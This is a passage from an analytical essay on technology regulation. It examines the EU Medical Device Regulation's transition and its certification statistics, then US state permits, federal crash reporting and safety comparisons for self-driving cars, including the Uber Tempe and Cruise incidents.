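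The law therefore required more checking while temporarily reducing the number of organisations allowed to do it. Only 18 notified bodies had a designation at the end of 2020. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), designation took 842 days on average, and 36 bodies had one by January 2023.

### Two postponements

The MDR gave manufacturers three years' notice. In April 2020, a month before it was due to apply, the EU postponed it by a year because of COVID-19. New devices have had to meet the MDR since 26 May 2021. Devices already certified under the old laws could stay on sale until their certificates expired, or until May 2024 at the latest. The first postponement did not change the May 2024 limit, so it shortened the overlap between the old and new systems from four years to three.

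| Products | Original date | After April 2020 | After March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New devices | May 2020 | May 2021 | May 2021 |
| Existing devices, higher risk | May 2024 | May 2024 | December 2027 |
| Existing devices, medium and lower risk | May 2024 | May 2024 | December 2028 |

By late 2022, the May 2024 deadline was clearly unworkable. Certifiers had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. At that pace, the Commission expected them to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, while 21,376 old certificates would expire between January 2023 and that date. Manufacturers would then have had to stop selling the affected devices, and hospitals might have run short. The Commission proposed an extension on 6 January 2023, and legislators adopted it that March as Regulation 2023/607. The Council of the EU's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage*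 describes the extension as staggered and conditional.

The danger was real, since certifiers had issued only 8,900 certificates under the new law even by the end of June 2024. But manufacturers had done much to create it. Four fifths of the 21,376 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Old certificates lasted at most five years, so many manufacturers had probably renewed under the old laws shortly before that route closed in 2021. They had also been slow to apply under the new law, even though certification usually takes more than a year. Some were surely unready, and others may have expected a second postponement after the first.

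### The price of the extra time

By 26 May 2024, a manufacturer that wanted to keep selling a device on an old certificate had to set up a quality system that met the MDR and apply to a notified body. It had to sign a contract with that body by 26 September 2024. The device still had to meet the old law and pose no unacceptable risk to health, and the manufacturer could not make significant changes to its design or intended purpose. The extension also revived many certificates that had expired since May 2021 and removed the final date for selling stock already with wholesalers.

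The application deadline got many manufacturers to apply. Applications rose by 5,563 in the four months that included it, the largest rise in the survey series, and by 2,050 in the next four. Many manufacturers waited until they faced a deadline with consequences, like the websites that dropped vendors in the last week before the GDPR took effect. An unconditional extension would probably have moved the rush to 2026 or 2027.

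The ban on significant changes stops manufacturers from selling what is practically a new product on an old certificate, but for several years it also rewards them for not improving their devices. Suppose a company sells an insulin pump on an old certificate and develops an algorithm that stops the pump sooner when blood sugar falls. EU guidance generally treats bug fixes and security patches as minor but a changed algorithm as significant. If the company adds the algorithm, it needs a new certificate before it can sell the pump again. If it leaves the pump unchanged, it can keep selling it until the end of 2028. The AI Act has a similar clause for high-risk systems already on the market.

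The size of this effect is unknown, because companies have no reason to report improvements they shelve. One indirect clue is that 9,724 of the 32,898 applications certifiers had received by February 2026 asked for changes to a certificate already issued under the MDR. Many of those changes may be administrative, but manufacturers evidently want to alter certified devices often, and makers of frozen devices presumably do too.

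### What the certifiers' figures show

The Commission has paid for regular surveys of notified bodies since 2023, and before that it collected the figures itself. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports the latest survey, in which all 53 notified bodies took part. The counts below are cumulative.

| Data up to | Applications | Certificates | Certificates per month since previous row |
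|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | – |
| March 2023 | 10,818 | 2,951 | 192 |
| June 2023 | 13,177 | 3,899 | 316 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 425 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 345 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 | 480 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 399 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 420 |
| June 2025 | 32,920 | 14,831 | 664 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 669 |
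| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 126 |

A few certifiers changed how they count before the last survey, which explains the fall in total applications and probably much of the drop in certificates per month. The jump of 4,431 applications in early 2025 also looks doubtful, because a second count in the same surveys rose by only 845.

Applications exceed certificates by 15,000, but this difference does not measure the backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates, and the applications include requests for changes and 989 that were refused. Only about 9,700 of the 18,000 certificates were first-time certificates, so the total is not the number of old certificates replaced.

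Growth in certificates slowed in 2025, according to the certifiers' trade association. Its members' total, which includes certificates under the sister regulation for laboratory tests, doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, then grew by 45 percent in 2025, from 11,292 to 16,453 (Eglovitch 2026, *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*). The number of certificates added each year fell by only 9 percent, from 5,665 in 2024 to 5,161 in 2025, and some of the 2024 growth came from new members joining. In the Austrian survey, which covers every certifier, the number of certificates issued under the MDR rose from 5,199 in the year to February 2025 to 5,833 in the following year, despite the recount.

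New work did fall. By the survey's second count, applications rose by about 8,500 in 2024 and 3,300 in 2025. As a result, Team-NB's members cut staff for the first time in more than ten years, according to its *Medical Device Survey 2025*. They had 8 percent fewer in-house assessors and 21 percent fewer subcontractors. Team-NB told Eglovitch that submissions were still falling, that it expected this to continue until legislators voted on a reform of the regulation, and that some certifiers might have to close.

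Two explanations fit the drop. Manufacturers of existing devices had to apply by May 2024, so a lull afterwards was inevitable. Others may be holding back because they expect easier rules, just as the coal plants in Florida and Texas put off installing scrubbers. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Team-NB has an interest in blaming politicians. But under both explanations, the lull results from the timing of the rules and demand will recover.

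Certifiers cannot add staff quickly, because training an assessor takes 12 to 18 months. At the pace of early 2026, about 2,400 first-time certificates a year, the total number of first-time certificates would reach roughly 16,500 by the end of 2028, compared with the 21,376 old certificates that were due to expire in 2023 and 2024. The gap of about 5,000 is not a count of devices that will disappear, since manufacturers have discontinued some devices and one new certificate may replace several old ones. Even so, it shows that certifiers have little room to handle another late rush with fewer staff.

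The shortage of certifiers was more severe in 2021 to 2023 than in 2026. By February 2026, 52 notified bodies could certify devices under the MDR. Manufacturers signed a contract within two months of applying in 65 percent of cases. Certifiers gave lack of resources as a reason for refusing an application only 30 times, compared with 131 for incomplete applications and 156 for products outside the certifier's remit. Assessment is still slow. Most certifiers say a new quality-system certificate takes 13 to 18 months from the contract. When the product also needs its own certificate, 41 percent say getting both takes more than 18 months. This is partly because manufacturers submit incomplete files. Only 14 of the 52 certifiers reported that more than half of the files they received were complete.

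More than half of device companies in the EU have also reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules, according to an EY study for the Commission cited by Eglovitch. Team-NB reports that certifiers withdrew 337 certificates in 2023, the year of the extension, and 1,090 in 2025, which is close to the level of the 2010s. The reasons for withdrawal include bankruptcies and failed audits. Withdrawals may have been low in 2023 because manufacturers used the extra time to put off deciding whether to drop products.

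### A reform before the transition ends

The EU is rewriting the regulation while manufacturers are still moving to it. The Commission proposed a simplification on 16 December 2025. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the main elements: lower risk classes for some devices, an end to the fixed five-year recertification cycle, a faster route for breakthrough devices, and predictable timetables for certifiers. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, with some additions. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the whole Parliament would vote in December 2026. Health ministers agreed the member states' negotiating position on 8 December, according to SigmaLive's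 *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text.

Both industry and certifiers have criticised the ministers' version. The industry group Pharma Deutschland objects in *MDR-Reform* that the text keeps a duty to recertify. TÜV-Verband, the association of German certifiers, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety, although its members earn money from those checks. Meanwhile, the Commission has already eased one requirement before the reform by publishing two acts that lengthen the list of well-established technologies exempt from clinical investigations, according to RAPS's *European Commission expands list of well-established technologies under MDR*. The original list included sutures, staples and bone screws.

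Companies that paid for early certificates met the strict version of the rules while their competitors kept selling under old certificates. If the reform passes, some of those competitors will never have to meet that version.

### Deaths avoided and deaths caused

In *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* (July 2026), Gandjour tries to weigh the regulation's benefits against its harms in Germany, using a three-part model that compares the MDR with a continuation of the old laws.

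The first part estimates how many deaths safer devices would prevent. German authorities recorded 184 device-related deaths from 2005 to 2015, or about 17 a year, which is certainly an undercount. Scaling British and American figures to Germany's population gives 300 to 2,500 a year. Gandjour assumes that the MDR prevents 75 percent of them, which yields 225 to 1,875 deaths avoided a year. No data support the 75 percent, which is the midpoint of an assumed range from 50 to 100 percent. The MDR has not been in force long enough for anyone to measure its effect.

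The second part estimates deaths from devices that manufacturers withdraw because certification costs too much. It starts from D, the number of deaths that medical devices prevent each year, which Gandjour puts at 13,000 to 25,000. The figure comes from gains in German life expectancy over twenty years and from American estimates of how much of such gains medical technology explains. The upper end includes the benefits of surgery as well as devices. Then:

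deaths = D × w × [b × n × (1 − c₁) + (1 − b) × (1 − n) × (1 − c₂)]

Here w is the share of devices withdrawn, b is the share of the benefit that goes to patients who depend on niche devices, such as children and people with rare diseases, and n is the share of withdrawn devices that are niche. Doctors can find a substitute for a share c₁ of niche devices and a share c₂ of other devices. The central case is 19,000 × 0.15 × [0.10 × 0.40 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.30], or about 535 deaths a year.

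The third part covers temporary shortages while devices wait for a certificate. It equals D multiplied by the length of the delay and by the share of the devices' benefit that patients lose during it.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented each year by safer devices | 225 | about 1,050 | 1,875 |
| Deaths each year from withdrawn devices | 163 | 535 | 1,589 |
| One-off deaths from certification delays | 702 | 1,330 | 2,400 |

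The central figure for safer devices is the midpoint of the range and matches the break-even points that Gandjour reports. The model estimates net harm in 28 percent of 1,000 random draws of the values in the first two rows. That percentage depends on the ranges chosen for the draws, so it is weak evidence of the actual probability of net harm.

The high estimates are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 1,884 deaths from withdrawals and 4,200 from delays, but the main text gives 1,589 and 2,400. Putting the paper's high inputs into its formula gives 1,812 deaths from withdrawals, which matches neither figure.

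A more serious problem affects the central case. The formula uses the share of withdrawn devices that are niche but omits the share of all devices that are niche, which is needed to calculate how much of each group patients lose. Suppose 30 of every 100 devices are niche, and manufacturers withdraw 6 of those (20 percent) and 9 of the other 70 (12.9 percent). Applying those rates to the benefit of each group, with the paper's substitution rates, gives about 243 deaths from losing niche devices and 660 from losing the rest, or roughly 900 in total. Any other niche share gives at least that many. The regulation's central net benefit then falls from about 515 lives a year to at most 150, and the MDR would have to prevent nearly two thirds of device-related deaths to break even.

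The estimate for delays is based on a misreading. Gandjour assumes that about 16 percent of devices were unavailable at any one time, because 3,509 of 21,376 old certificates had already lapsed. In the Commission's document, the 3,509 certificates expired between May 2021 and December 2022 and are not part of the 21,376, which were still valid. A lapsed certificate also did not necessarily take a device off the market. National authorities agreed on a common way to bridge such gaps in December 2022, and the 2023 extension then restored many of the certificates. A manufacturer can usually keep selling the old device during the 13 to 18 months it waits for a new certificate.

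Those deaths are therefore better read as a rough guide to what the extension was meant to prevent. The model does not estimate the effect of the postponement, since it compares the MDR with the old laws and not with an MDR that took full effect on time. Its structure shows that such an estimate would have to weigh the benefit of keeping useful devices on sale against any lives lost by delaying the stricter evidence requirements. The model assumes, rather than estimates, how many lives those requirements would save.

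### Devices approved first in Europe

The best evidence that the old EU rules allowed riskier devices onto the market is a comparison with the United States. Gandjour cites a 2016 cohort study in the BMJ by Hwang and colleagues, which found that devices approved first in the EU were 2.9 times as likely to have a later safety alert or recall as devices approved first in the US. The US regulator generally required more clinical evidence for high-risk devices, while the EU did not require proof that they were effective.

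Some of the gap may reflect manufacturers' choices. Companies with novel devices and thin evidence had a strong incentive to start in Europe, so devices launched there first may have been riskier. Alerts and recalls also depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem, and they are not a count of injuries. Still, a threefold difference is hard to attribute entirely to selection, and it supports the case for the MDR's stricter evidence requirements.

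The study by Hwang and colleagues gives much less reason to oppose the 2023 extension. It compared devices from when they were new, whereas the extension covers devices that doctors have used for years and whose worst problems have often already come to light. New devices have had to meet the MDR since May 2021 and got no extra time in 2023. On this evidence, the earlier postponement was riskier because it gave new devices another year under the old rules.

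Certifiers could also deal with thin evidence by approving a device on conditions. Dobrzynska and colleagues asked 40 notified bodies how often they had done this for high-risk devices between 2012 and 2021. Thirteen replied, and conditions applied to about 1 percent of their certificates. In three cases, an implantable glucose sensor, a leadless pacemaker and a radioactive implant for cancer, the certifier required the manufacturer to enrol every patient in a registry, run a follow-up study and report every three months. The certifier later cancelled one certificate, lifted the conditions on another device and continued the study of the third. Supporters of delay hope for this kind of learning, which happened here because the conditions forced manufacturers to collect data. Only a third of the certifiers replied, so it is unclear how common such cases were.

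### What the missing database hides

The MDR created EUDAMED, the European database on medical devices, to bring together records of devices, manufacturers, certificates, clinical studies, inspections and serious incidents, with much of it open to the public. In early 2025, Dobrzynska and colleagues described it as still not fully working and noted that certificates under the old laws had never been public. EUbusiness reported that the EU decided in 2024 to launch the database in parts and to make manufacturers warn of coming shortages. Medtech Insight expected registration to become compulsory from late 2025 (*Council Of EU Agrees To Speedier Launch Of Medtech Database*). The first four parts became compulsory in May 2026, and they did not include the part for incident reports.

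Manufacturers have not been the main obstacle. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's separate survey of companies, 89 percent of 213 respondents had registered in EUDAMED as manufacturers by early 2026, although the sample was self-selected and probably overrepresents diligent companies.

Without the incident data, even deaths are hard to count. The most recent comprehensive German figures end in 2015, six years before the MDR applied, so no series covers the periods before and after the change. Gandjour cites an Australian estimate that authorities hear of only about 0.5 percent of adverse events with devices. If that held for deaths, Germany's 17 reported deaths a year would imply more than 3,000 actual ones. Deaths are surely reported more often than minor faults, but in the United States nearly a quarter of device-related deaths in the regulator's database were filed under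 other categories, such as injury or malfunction. Relying on deaths because they are hard to hide works less well here than usual, since a doctor may never connect a patient's death with the implant.

The long transition could have provided an unusually good test of whether stricter certification makes devices safer. Gandjour's whole estimate depends on the assumption that it does. Since 2021, devices with old certificates and devices with new ones have been on sale side by side, in the same hospitals and under the same reporting duties. Researchers could compare the incident rates of the two groups if they had a database linking each incident to the device's identifier and certificate, along with figures on how many devices were in use. They would have to allow for manufacturers' tendency to certify their best-tested products first. The last of the old certificates for existing devices expire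 at the end of 2028, after which the two groups will no longer be on sale together.

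## Self-driving cars: permits by state and mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars in the United States, unlike medical devices in the EU, are subject to different rules in different places at the same time, and there is a public record of the incidents that companies must report. No federal agency approves a driverless car before it goes on the road. States decide who may run one, and their decisions have varied widely. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has also required companies to report crashes. Its record doesn't include how far the cars drove, which makes it harder to compare states.

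### What each state asks for

California approves self-driving cars in stages, through two agencies. Since 2014, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has let companies test with a trained driver behind the wheel, which is the first stage. A company can then apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat, which California has allowed since April 2018, and after that to deploy, or offer the cars to the public. Charging passengers requires separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates ride-hailing companies.

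The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a stricter version of its permit stages on 28 April 2026. Companies must now complete 50,000 test miles at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The law firm Covington (2026) notes that companies also face tougher demands for a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the car is safe enough, and that the Commission's requirements for robotaxis have not changed. A start-up with ten test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 50 days to drive 50,000 miles, while the fleet of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drives that far in a few hours.

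Arizona required much less. In 2015 its governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support testing. A second order in March 2018 required any company running driverless cars to certify that the cars obeyed traffic law and could stop safely if the system failed. To charge fares, Waymo needed only the kind of permit Arizona gives ride-hailing firms.

Texas required even less until recently. A 2017 law let companies run driverless cars on any road without applying to anyone, provided the cars followed traffic law and carried insurance and a recording device. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature passed a law requiring operators to hold an authorisation. According to the state motor vehicle department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the law took effect on 1 September 2025, the final rules followed on 27 February 2026, and the authorisation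 requirement became enforceable on 28 May. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists the conditions, which largely repeat those of 2017 and add little that a serious operator wouldn't already have. The bigger change is that the department can now suspend or revoke an authorisation. It also opened a public complaint process when enforcement began, as described in TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

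Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in early 2026, after the law passed but before enforcement began. The timing is weak evidence that the company was rushing to beat the rule, because it was also opening in states with no new rule, and the authorisation was so easy to get that it had little reason to hurry.

### When driverless service began and how large it is

The table gives the first driverless rides that members of the public could pay for. The fleet sizes are Bloomberg's estimates for September 2026, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). They cover only Waymo, although Tesla and others also run robotaxis. The mileage is Waymo's own count of miles with no human driver in the car.

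| State | First paid driverless rides | Waymo cars, September 2026 | Waymo driverless miles to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | October 2020 (Waymo) | over 500 | 92.1 million |
| California | June 2022 (Cruise), August 2023 (Waymo) | over 2,100 | 149.5 million |
| Texas | December 2022 (Cruise), March 2025 (Waymo) | over 450 | 21.1 million (Austin only) |
| Georgia | June 2025 (Waymo) | over 200 | 8.6 million |
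| Florida | January 2026 (Waymo) | over 250 | not published |
| Tennessee | 2026 (Waymo) | over 100 | not published |
| Colorado | September 2026 (Waymo) | dozens | not published |

Permits did not decide how fast self-driving cars were deployed. Companies deployed first in Arizona, then in California, and then in Texas, whereas permit rules alone would have put Texas first and California last. California, which has the heaviest requirements, now has about four times as many Waymo cars as Arizona.

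Permit rules delayed Waymo somewhat. It began driving without anyone at the wheel in Arizona in November 2017, five months before California allowed it. In December 2022, Waymo asked California's Public Utilities Commission to let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The Commission postponed its vote twice and approved the request in August 2023, about eight months after the application. The two waits total a little over a year, while almost three years separated Waymo's paid services in Phoenix and San Francisco. Differences between the cities probably explain the rest of the gap. Phoenix has wide, dry streets that suit an early system, while San Francisco has fog, hills and crowded junctions. San Francisco also has dense demand for rides and is close to Waymo's engineers, which helps explain why the fleet there grew so large once it had permission.

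Texas provides the best evidence that company choices affect when driverless services open. Waymo gave its first fully driverless ride on a public road in Austin in 2015, then concentrated on Phoenix. Texas's 2017 law removed almost every legal obstacle, but Waymo took another seven and a half years to open in Austin.

Waymo has also recently launched in several states at once. It began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa together in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa then opened to everyone on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). San Diego kept to the same schedule as the other cities even though it required permits from two agencies. Later in October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five metro areas, three of them in California (Lambert, 2026,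 *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo's experience understates how much the requirements hinder smaller firms, though, because a company with Alphabet's money is the least likely to give up over a permit. The table omits companies that never started. Permits also influence where a company goes first, and Arizona's welcome may have drawn Waymo to Phoenix as much as the weather did. The waits of five and eight months are therefore a minimum for the delay that permits caused. The maximum would be the whole gap of almost three years, which seems much too high given how long Waymo stayed away from Texas.

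### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began giving rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without the $150 test permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person at the wheel was always supervising. California's DMV disagreed and cancelled the registrations of the 16 cars a week later. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where Governor Ducey publicly welcomed them.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software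 was driving, and had programmed that software to delay hard braking for one second to avoid false alarms. The car's only operator was watching a television show on a phone. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one a few months before.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department among the contributing factors. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

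California's permit rules would not have changed how Uber's car drove on the night it killed Herzberg in Tempe. The permit required a trained person behind the wheel, which the car had, but California did not examine the braking software or require a second crew member. The common account, that Uber fled regulation and then killed someone, leaves out that Uber obtained the California permit in March 2017 and was testing in both states when Herzberg died. Uber did move its cars out of California within days because of a permit dispute, which shows how easily test fleets cross state lines and how a strict state can shift risk to a lenient one.

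California required companies to report every collision. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode during the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, so even an official who read the reports carefully might have missed the danger.

The crash also gives very little information about Uber's fatality rate. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles, and the 95 percent confidence interval for one death over that distance runs from about 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles. That range includes the average for American drivers, about 1.2. The case is also famous because somebody died, while companies that moved to Arizona and hurt no one get little attention. Waymo, for example, kept driving there and opened to the public two and a half years later.

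### The federal reporting order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least certain conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the human watches the road and stays responsible. A company must report a crash if either kind of system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The first version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, and NHTSA set it to run for three years.

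NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order in 2021, 2023 and April 2025. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away. Companies report less serious crashes involving automated systems monthly. They can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for not reporting, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

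NHTSA relaxed the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency itself often followed up only several days later, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

The order runs until April 2028, three years after its issue, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. It asked for comments in March 2026 and received fourteen, mostly in favour of continuing. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) responds to them and keeps the order unchanged for now. Federal agencies need White House approval to collect information, and people need not answer a request that lacks it. The approval from March 2023 lasted three years. NHTSA's notice of May 2026 asks for a "reinstatement", which suggests a lapse, but its supporting statement calls the approval current. Companies evidently kept filing, since NHTSA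 has published reports up to mid-May 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Federal crash reporting has thus come at least five years before any federal rule on driving behaviour, which is roughly the sequence that supporters of learning before regulating recommend.

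### How a new threshold changes the count

Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however small. Now they must report a crash with no serious outcome only if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, if the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or object. NHTSA designed these limits to exclude many crashes where someone else bumps into a stationary robotaxi.

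Suppose a robotaxi company drives 10 million miles in the last year of the old rule and 10 million in the first year of the new one, and has exactly the same crashes both times:

| Type of crash | Crashes each year | Reports, old rule | Reports, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious outcome | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Damage over $1,000 only | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Minor damage, robotaxi alone or struck something | 10 | 10 | 10 |
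| Minor damage, another vehicle struck the robotaxi | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Reports fall by a third and the apparent crash rate drops from 6 to 4 per million miles, though the cars are no safer. If the company had also expanded to 15 million miles in the second year, it would have had 90 crashes and filed 60 reports, so the public count would have stayed flat while crashes rose by half.

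Two other changes push the count down. A car's manufacturer and its operator used to file separate reports on the same crash, and now one report is usually enough. Makers of Level 2 systems no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed. NHTSA keeps the data from before 16 June 2025 in a separate archive, and a chart that joins the two files will show a drop caused by the change in reporting rules. Crashes involving a death, a hospital trip or an airbag deployment had to be reported under both versions, so they give a better trend.

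The number of crashes a company reports also depends on how it learns about them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit data after a crash may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. This matters most for Level 2 systems in private cars, because robotaxi operators monitor their cars closely and probably miss very few crashes.

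Several commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage as well. It refused, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support scorecards comparing companies, and that mileage would add to the reporting burden. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also concludes that the reports cannot support such comparisons without a model of exposure. NHTSA can still ask for mileage in an investigation, but the public has to rely on whatever the companies choose to publish. Each company could report its total miles per quarter with almost no effort.

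Even published mileage can mislead when researchers split it up. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, counts 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 in the federal data and estimates that the cars drove about 116 million miles. It divides those miles among four metro areas by each one's share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. That gives Phoenix, where Waymo started, too many miles and the newer cities too few. Comparing those shares with Waymo's totals for June 2026 gives each area's share of driving in the first half of 2026, which produces quite different rates:

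| Metro area | Crashes | Per million miles, shares up to 2025 | Per million miles, shares in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 5.7 |

The true rates probably lie between the two columns. In the first column, Austin's rate is three and a half times Phoenix's. In the second, the difference is only about a quarter. Someone could easily have mistaken the rest of the gap in the first column for an effect of Texas's looser rules.

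### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metro areas up to June 2026. The company takes its own crashes from the federal reports. For human drivers, it takes crashes recorded by the police in the same areas, adjusts the rate towards the streets where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported. It then estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo publishes the differences, and they imply roughly these totals:

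| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 435 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

These numbers count every crash, whoever was at fault. The newest peer-reviewed version is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), accepted by the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. It found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists than the human benchmarks. Waymo also highlights 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

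Waymo employees did that work, so an outside check is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund, provided one in July 2026. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion human miles in the same places and years, and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). This reduction is smaller than the one Waymo found, but police-reportable crashes include many minor ones, for which Waymo's advantage may well be smaller. In Austin the robotaxis had a higher crash rate than humans, but that result comes from a small number of early miles, because Waymo did not open to the public there until March 2025.

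Another objection concerns unreported human crashes. A robotaxi company has to report small collisions that two human drivers would settle between themselves. Waymo's benchmark corrects for this with an estimate that police records miss about a third of injury crashes. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall to about 700, and the reduction would still be roughly 73 percent. Insurance claims avoid the problem because people have a financial reason to file them. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), working with the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers and found 88 percent fewer for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. The advantage was nearly as large against drivers of recent car models, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from Waymo's newer vehicles.

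*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) deals with the mismatch by filtering the federal reports before comparing them with a national sample of police-reported crashes. It uses two definitions of a crash that the police would have recorded. One sets an objective minimum, such as a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other uses a written rubric to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The paper accepts a difference only if it holds under both. The rubric seems to work, since police were involved in 13 percent of the crashes it graded "no", 24 percent of those graded "maybe" and 50 percent of those graded "yes". The paper also shows that the American safety record of driverless cars comes almost entirely from one company. Among crashes in the comparison period of cars with no human operator, on board or remote, 455 involved Waymo and one involved another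 company.

Other limits are harder to fix. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not hold on an unfamiliar rural road in snow (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also still too rare to compare. At the national average, human drivers would have killed about three people over 270 million miles, and a difference between three deaths and one or two could easily be chance. Finally, the comparison is per mile, but a robotaxi drives some miles empty between passengers. Replacing a private car trip with a robotaxi ride therefore adds traffic and prevents fewer injuries than the per-mile figures imply.

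Even if we discount the evidence generously, Waymo's cars very probably injure people much less often than human drivers do on the same streets. The table implies about three fewer injury crashes for every million miles that Waymo drives in place of humans. If the eight-month wait for the California Commission prevented 5 million such miles, which is a guess, it led to about 15 extra injury crashes. But the Commission could not have been confident of this in 2022, and its other applicant was Cruise.

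### Cruise: from a crash to closure

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main rival, had passed every stage of California's permit system. In August 2023 the Commission let both companies charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her. It then misjudged what had happened and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

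Cruise met regulators the next day. It says it played them the full video, while the DMV says it saw only the part up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Staff had planned to play the video without explaining it, and a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the federal order also left out the dragging.

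On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing a risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and then recalled 950 cars to change the software. The chief executive resigned in November. The penalties came much later:

| Date | Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
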